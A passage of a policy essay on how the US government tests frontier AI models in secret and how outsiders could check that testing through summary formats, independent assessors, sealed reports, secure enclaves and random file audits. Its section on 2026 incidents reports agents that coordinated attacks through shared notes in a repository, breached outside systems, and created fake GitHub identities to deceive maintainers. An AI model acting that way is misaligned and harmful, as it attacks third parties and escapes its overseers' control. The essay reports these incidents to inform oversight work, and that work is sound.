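| Safeguards | On, off or both, and whether testers got past them | Yes, until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Result | Above or below a stated threshold | Yes, if the threshold describes a narrow task |
| Disagreements | Objections by testers or the developer | Somewhat, if an objection points to a weakness |
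| Action taken | A fix, a delay, a restriction or nothing | Yes, if a serious weakness is still open |
| Declassification review | A fixed date | No |

Here is an invented summary that tells readers almost nothing:

> The agency has completed a national security evaluation of Heron 4 in close partnership with its developer. Experts from across the government examined the model in a secure environment. The agency has shared its findings with the developer, which is committed to strong safeguards.

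The agency could publish this if Heron 4 had failed every task or if it had broken into a power station. An informative version, also invented, might look like this:

> From March 1 to March 19, 2027, nine staff from the agency and a national laboratory spent 1,000 hours testing Heron 4.2, the version released on April 5. They tested its hacking ability, but not biological weapons, nuclear weapons or loss of control. The threshold is breaking into a defended company network without human help in at least two of ten attempts. Heron 4.2 was above the threshold with safeguards off and below it with safeguards on, but testers found one way past the safeguards. The developer changed its filter and delayed the release by a week, and the agency confirmed that the method no longer worked. Two testers thought three weeks was too short to examine attacks on industrial equipment. The agency will review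 its classified report for release by March 2029.

A legislator could ask who had tested Heron for biological risks, what the two dissenting testers wanted to do with more time, and whether a week was enough to fix the filter. An attacker would learn that the model is good at hacking, which its users would soon find out anyway, and that an old trick no longer works.

The fields that are dangerous to publish describe an unfixed weakness or a specific step towards a weapon. Officials can withhold the first kind until the weakness is fixed and use broad categories for the second. For example, a summary can safely mention "hacking" without naming the type of industrial controller that the model defeats. For nuclear weapons, even the threshold may have to stay secret. The agency could then publish only whether the model was above it and whether the threshold had changed since the last summary.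 The Drell panel and the spent fuel committee separated conclusions from details in much the same way.

Officials also need a fixed rule for what to withhold, and the safest is to choose in advance which fields to publish for each kind of test, then publish those fields whatever the result. The choice would be easier to defend if officials made it before the first test. If they published good results and withheld bad ones, an attacker could infer from a withheld result which model to steal. Readers would not know what to infer from a withheld result if officials decided case by case.

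Nothing in this format stops an agency from filling in the fields falsely. For that, somebody else has to be able to check.

### Independent assessors

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes bringing outside experts into the process under EO 14409. Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. The order is less clear than Liu suggests about whether the director decides which models meet the standard, but the concern is sound even if the director only sets it.

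Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centres as assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres work for government sponsors under agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu's candidates include MITRE's national security centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and have worked on AI or cybersecurity. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

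Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts. Time may be a bigger problem than money, because a ten-day review would use at least a third of the government's time with a covered model. The centres could avoid most of the delay by reviewing the benchmark and threshold before a model arrives, then checking only that the testers applied them properly.

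Assessors who are independent of developers may still depend on the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors and pay many of them, and the NSA, whose work they would assess, is part of the department. IDA's recent experience shows how much a centre depends on its sponsor. The 2025 reorganisation of DOT&E ended IDA's support for the office, and some staff then lost access to IDA's central store of test data for about two months, according to GAO findings quoted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. An assessor would be much harder to ignore if the department could not cancel its contract halfway through a review and if its report went to Congress as well as to the department.

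### Sealing a report

An agency can prove later that it did not rewrite a secret report, without showing the report to anyone now. The method is called a cryptographic commitment:

1. When the testers finish, the agency joins the report to a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters.
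2. The agency publishes the fingerprint with the date and keeps the report and the random number secret.
3. Anyone who later receives both can repeat the calculation. If somebody has changed even a comma, the fingerprint will be different.

The random number stops outsiders from working out the file's contents by testing guesses. Without it, an outsider who suspected that a short file contained either "above" or "below" could calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one matched.

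The check would be useful even if the public never saw the report. A cleared congressional aide could confirm that the committee's copy was the version the testers had finished in March, not a milder one from May. If the agency made a separate fingerprint for each section, it could release one section years later and prove that its wording had not changed.

A commitment cannot prove that the report was true or that the test was good, because a false report has a valid fingerprint too. It also does not force the agency to reveal the report. An agency could commit to two reports with opposite conclusions and later reveal the more convenient one. To prevent this, it would have to publish one numbered fingerprint for each test, in a list that it could not change without being noticed.

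### Tests that neither side can see into

Other methods aim to make the test result itself verifiable. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how a developer could use one to prove that a secret model reaches a certain accuracy on a given set of questions. The proof would cover only that set, and it would be valid even if the questions were too easy.

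Secure hardware is the more practical approach for now. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. The chip also measures the software loaded in the enclave and signs a statement about it that someone elsewhere can check. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes, the strength of this evidence depends partly on trust in the chip's manufacturer.

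*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) describes a way to run AI safety benchmarks in an enclave. The developer loads the model, and the auditor loads the questions and the scoring program. The enclave runs the test, and the signed result goes into a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed. A prototype showed that the design was feasible by running typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

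Developers have since tried the approach on a leading commercial model. An early pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with AISI and Anthropic used an open-source model in place of Claude, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations of its own Gemini, in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and Google could not see the test questions. The industry group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied unpublished questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the Gemini pilots as the first of their kind. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations.

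Enclaves would help with some problems in classified testing. The NNSA and Anthropic could in principle have used one to test their nuclear classifier on real prompts instead of invented ones. But security officials would have to allow secret questions onto a computer outside their control, and a chip's signed statement may not persuade them to. The method also works best for automated tests, because it can prove which program produced a score but not whether a weapons scientist who spent a week questioning a model drew the right conclusion.

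### Drawing ten files from forty

Human judgments require somebody with a clearance to read the files. Reading all of them may be impractical, but a random sample can reveal a lot.

Suppose an agency has finished 40 evaluations, and in eight of them the summary does not match the test records. An auditor draws ten files at random. The first has a 32/40 chance of being sound. If it is, the second has a 31/39 chance, and so on. The chance of drawing ten sound files and missing the problem entirely is:

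32/40 × 31/39 × … × 23/31 ≈ 7.6%

So the auditor would find at least one bad file about 92% of the time while reading a quarter of the total. A sample is much less reliable when the problem is rare:

| Deficient files out of 40 | Chance of missing all with 5 drawn | With 10 drawn | With 20 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 56% | 24% |
| 4 | 57% | 30% | 5% |
| 8 | 31% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

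A sample of ten is therefore a good check on whether an agency's summaries are generally honest, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous evaluation. To find one, the auditor should also deliberately choose files, such as those on the most capable models or those in which testers disagreed.

The calculation assumes that the list of 40 is complete and that the agency cannot influence the draw. A public list of numbered fingerprints would help show that the list is complete. The auditor could prevent the agency from influencing the draw by choosing the files with dice once the list was final. The agency would have no time to tidy up the chosen files, and any change to a sealed report would show.

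It also assumes that the auditor recognises a bad file. If the auditor notices the problem in only half of the deficient files drawn, the chance of finding nothing rises from 7.6% to about 33%. An inspector general's office could run the draw and protect the auditors from pressure, but it would need to hire people who know how to test AI models. The result would be easy to publish, because a statement such as "We drew ten of 40 files, and in two the summary did not match the records" discloses no secrets. The statement is also informative, because it would have been different if all ten had matched.

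## Does the secrecy hide dangerous findings or a lack of testing?

Outsiders do not know whether the US government's undisclosed AI tests found serious dangers, found little, or hardly took place. The public record would look the same in all three cases, because since June 2026 the White House has kept CAISI from publishing reports on any model, regardless of their findings. Indirect evidence suggests different answers for different risks. Competent testers would almost certainly have found substantial hacking ability, for example, but there is almost no such evidence about nuclear weapons.

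### Why silence should not change an estimate

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that the tests found serious dangers, a 30% chance that they found little, and a 40% chance that the government tested little. The reader then sees that officials have published nothing. To update each estimate, the reader multiplies it by the probability of silence in that case and divides by the total. Under a blanket rule, the probability of silence is always 1:

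P(serious dangers | silence) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.3

The other two estimates don't change either. The officials' silence therefore doesn't show that they are hiding something or that there is no bad news.

If officials instead always published reassuring results and withheld alarming ones, silence would rule out the possibility that the tests had found little. The chance of serious dangers would then rise to 0.3/0.7, or 43%.

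The decision to impose a blanket rule might itself be a clue. If officials were twice as likely to impose one after seeing something dangerous, the chance of serious dangers would rise from 30% to 46%. But if they were twice as likely to impose one when they had thin testing to hide, the chance of thin testing would rise from 40% to 57%. So the conclusion depends on what the reader already believes about officials' motives.

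One published number would be more useful. Suppose an agency announced whether it had spent more than 500 working hours on a model. Suppose also that 60% of properly tested models get that much time, whatever the testers find, compared with 10% if testing is thin. The reader's estimates would then change as follows:

| Possibility | Before | More than 500 hours | 500 hours or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
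| Tests found serious dangers | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| Tests found little | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| Little testing | 40% | 10% | 60% |

An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of hours, but a reader's estimate of the chance that testing was thin would fall to a quarter or rise by half, depending on the figure. The first two possibilities would stay equally likely. To help the reader choose between them, the agency would have to publish whether the model was above a threshold. An agency could also inflate its hours, for instance by counting time staff spent waiting for automated tests to finish.

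### Signs of real testing

The best evidence of real testing is NIST's statement on May 5, 2026, that more than 40 evaluations had been completed, some on models that were still unreleased. That is roughly two a month since CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with developers in 2024.

The figure does not show how thorough the evaluations were. CAISI's week of testing Claude Opus 4.6 on hundreds of challenges might count as one evaluation, and so might an afternoon of automated questions. The total also seems to include tests of models already on sale, and NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release, when the results could have affected the decision to release. The figure dates from May, so it does not show how much testing CAISI did after the halt.

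By then the centre had agreements with five developers. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* does not list Meta among them. The government had renegotiated the two older agreements, which suggests that it expected to use them. But an agreement only gives testers a chance to examine a model.

The index that Bot Mutiny described lists 28 messages between the government and AI labs that name trusted partners for a covered model, so officials had apparently decided that at least one model was above the classified threshold. That decision is the closest thing in the public record to a serious finding from the new process. The index doesn't show how officials reached it. They may have tested the model for a month or accepted the developer's own results.

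By August, officials had also dealt with several specific models. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the June export order, and worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. This is good evidence that officials were examining new models, but weaker evidence that they were testing them systematically, because a single way around the safeguards could have been enough to prompt the order against Anthropic.

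### A small centre with no permanent director

The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November called CAISI "tiny". *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that Fall had resigned after three months and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would stand in. Raman was still doing both jobs in November. A centre with a part-time leader may struggle to recruit senior scientists or resist pressure from the White House, but its technical staff can still run tests.

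Accounts of the centre's budget differ in whether they include a loan. Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years from a federal technology fund.

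If the centre had spent all $40 million from those three years on the 40 evaluations, the average cost would have been $1 million. The real average must be much lower, because the centre also writes guidance and standards and had not spent the whole sum by May. But other agencies lend it experts, so its own spending understates the effort that went into some tests.

IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the centre's $15 million budget would pay for about 43 people if it spent nothing on computing or contractors, so it probably employs fewer.

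IFP estimates that even a limited centre would need $26 million a year. This would pay for basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, including tests of their use in hacking and in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Carrying out everything in the president's AI Action Plan would take $84 million. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to the lower estimate.

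CAISSI's finances are weak evidence about secret hacking tests, because the NSA has its own staff and a classified budget. They are stronger evidence about tests for other dangers, because EO 14409 requires benchmarks only for hacking. Agencies may still test whether a model helps to make a biological weapon or acts against its instructions, but the order doesn't require them to, so much of that work may depend on CAISSI, which is a small centre.

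The length of the voluntary framework is also almost no evidence of whether there was enough testing. Critics could object that seven pages seems short for a system meant to vet the world's most capable models, but a document about access doesn't need to contain the tests, and the benchmarking process is separate.

The 30-day limit on the government's early access is a more serious constraint, though it still allows a lot of work. Ten people working eight hours a day could put in about 1,760 hours in a month with 22 working days. A month is plenty for a test like CAISI's week-long one of Opus 4.6, but too short for anything like the NNSA's year of red teaming.

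Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government reportedly told companies to submit models as close to ready for launch as possible. Testers then examine something close to what the public will get, but the developer has less time to fix the problems they find and may already have used earlier versions internally for months.

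### What outsiders found in the same models

Published tests limit how surprising a secret result could be, especially about hacking. A secret NSA report that the leading models are good at hacking would not be surprising, given what is already public. Before the halt, CAISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve most of a set of difficult hacking exercises. In August, Britain's AISI disclosed 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own hacking tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, Nolan reports.

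For hacking, these results nearly rule out one of the three possibilities, that American testers examined Mythos 5 competently and found little. They almost certainly either found serious abilities or did not look hard enough.

A secret finding could still differ from public ones in its details. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro much further behind the leading American models than the developer's figures did. In 2025 CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI then had to fix. So an extra team of testers can change a model's ranking or find a particular weakness, even when the model's general abilities are well known. The NSA may also test models on military or industrial targets that no public benchmark includes.

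| Risk | Public evidence about recent models | How far a secret finding could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Scores and incident reports from AISI, the developers and, until May 2026, CAISI | Little on general ability, but a lot on particular targets |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Mainly the developers' own trials and expert ratings | Considerably |
| Nuclear weapons | No published results | There is nothing to compare it with |
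| Agents acting outside their instructions | AISI's escape tests and several incidents | Little on whether it happens, but more on how often |

Outside evidence about biological and chemical weapons is harder to interpret because the experts disagree. The chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic were split over whether it gave expert help. A classified test could support either view without contradicting the public record.

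### What the 2026 incidents add

Several of the incidents in which AI agents entered real systems began during tests. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the attack on Hugging Face to early May. Agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Eventually they used it as a kind of message board, where they shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July.

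Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems after the testing firm Irregular misconfigured the test, which gave the model internet access. Irregular said that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, and compared the incident to one that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. In the British case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had also turned off important safeguards. The agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive people who maintain software there. AISI traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but did not fully understand why the agents had turned to real targets.

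The incidents confirm that the models can hack real systems. They also show that measuring a model's abilities is not the same as predicting its behavior. A benchmark that counts completed hacking exercises would correctly identify Mythos 5 as dangerous in the hands of a criminal, but it might not reveal that the model would attack somebody outside the exercise on its own initiative.

It is less clear what the incidents imply about the American government's tests. Officials may have seen the same behaviour and warned developers privately. They publish no findings, so the lack of a public warning proves nothing. But a clear warning would probably have led companies to check their test environments for internet access, so the incidents are modest evidence that no effective warning had reached them. The government's action against Anthropic in June does not change this, because officials were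 worried about a different danger, users getting round the safeguards.

The framework might not have caught the problem at OpenAI either. The government asks for models that are nearly ready for release, but the agents were already leaving notes during an internal evaluation in May.

### Who suspects what

Officials have said little in public about how thorough the tests are. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but this does not show how good the tests are.

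The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) offers a better defence of the secrecy, one the administration had not made publicly by September. Sophisticated adversaries who read the rules could learn what the government checks and what it misses. But the article argues that the government could still publish who conducts a review and how long it takes. The defence also applies to gaps in testing. If agencies had not tested models for biological risks, announcing this could help an attacker choose a method. But if they also hid the gap from Congress, members would not know they needed to fund the missing tests.

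Some critics fear that officials will tone down findings or abuse the secrecy. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the records case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. These critics have good reason to worry about the incentives, but none identifies a particular finding that officials suppressed.

IFP's explanation is that the government lacks capacity. It says the government was largely unprepared for Mythos and GPT-5.5, despite more than a year of warnings. CISA, which now helps design the classified benchmarks, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP also complains that policymakers get few briefings on advanced AI, all of them general, because the government has too few experts.

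IFP wants a much larger budget for CAISI, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and had trouble competing with private employers for testing experts. His statement is stronger evidence than the critics' complaints because he speaks for the administration and had reportedly been helping to manage CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, told Kratsios that it probably needed closer to $100 million.

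Both groups of critics could be right. A short-staffed agency can still find something alarming in the few tests it runs, and officials may then have reason to hide both the finding and the lack of testing.

### Control over who gets a model

Secrecy may also protect officials' freedom to decide who gets a powerful model first. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers can use them, without outside oversight. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Fortune that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Secrecy could protect this freedom whether the tests found serious dangers, found little or barely took place.

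There are good reasons to give some organisations early access. EO 14409 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help with their defences, including covered models where appropriate. A bank that gets a model a month early can look for flaws in its systems before criminals have the same tool. But officials could also use such a valuable advantage to reward some companies and punish others.

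The refusal to publish any criteria for choosing trusted partners is better evidence for this suspicion than the withheld records are. General criteria would be much less useful to an attacker than a test result might be. Although 28 of the 30 withheld records concern trusted partners, Protect Democracy had specifically asked for the documents identifying those partners, so their share of the total mostly reflects the request.

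Officials may also have discretion because they have not finished the rules. A person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that the government had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that reportedly determine which models the framework covers. Vague terms give officials room to favour one company over another, even if nobody intended it.

Officials could let outsiders check for favouritism, without naming customers, by publishing how many trusted partners each developer proposed and how many the government approved. If officials approved nine out of ten of one company's proposed partners but only two out of ten of a rival's, Congress would know to ask why.
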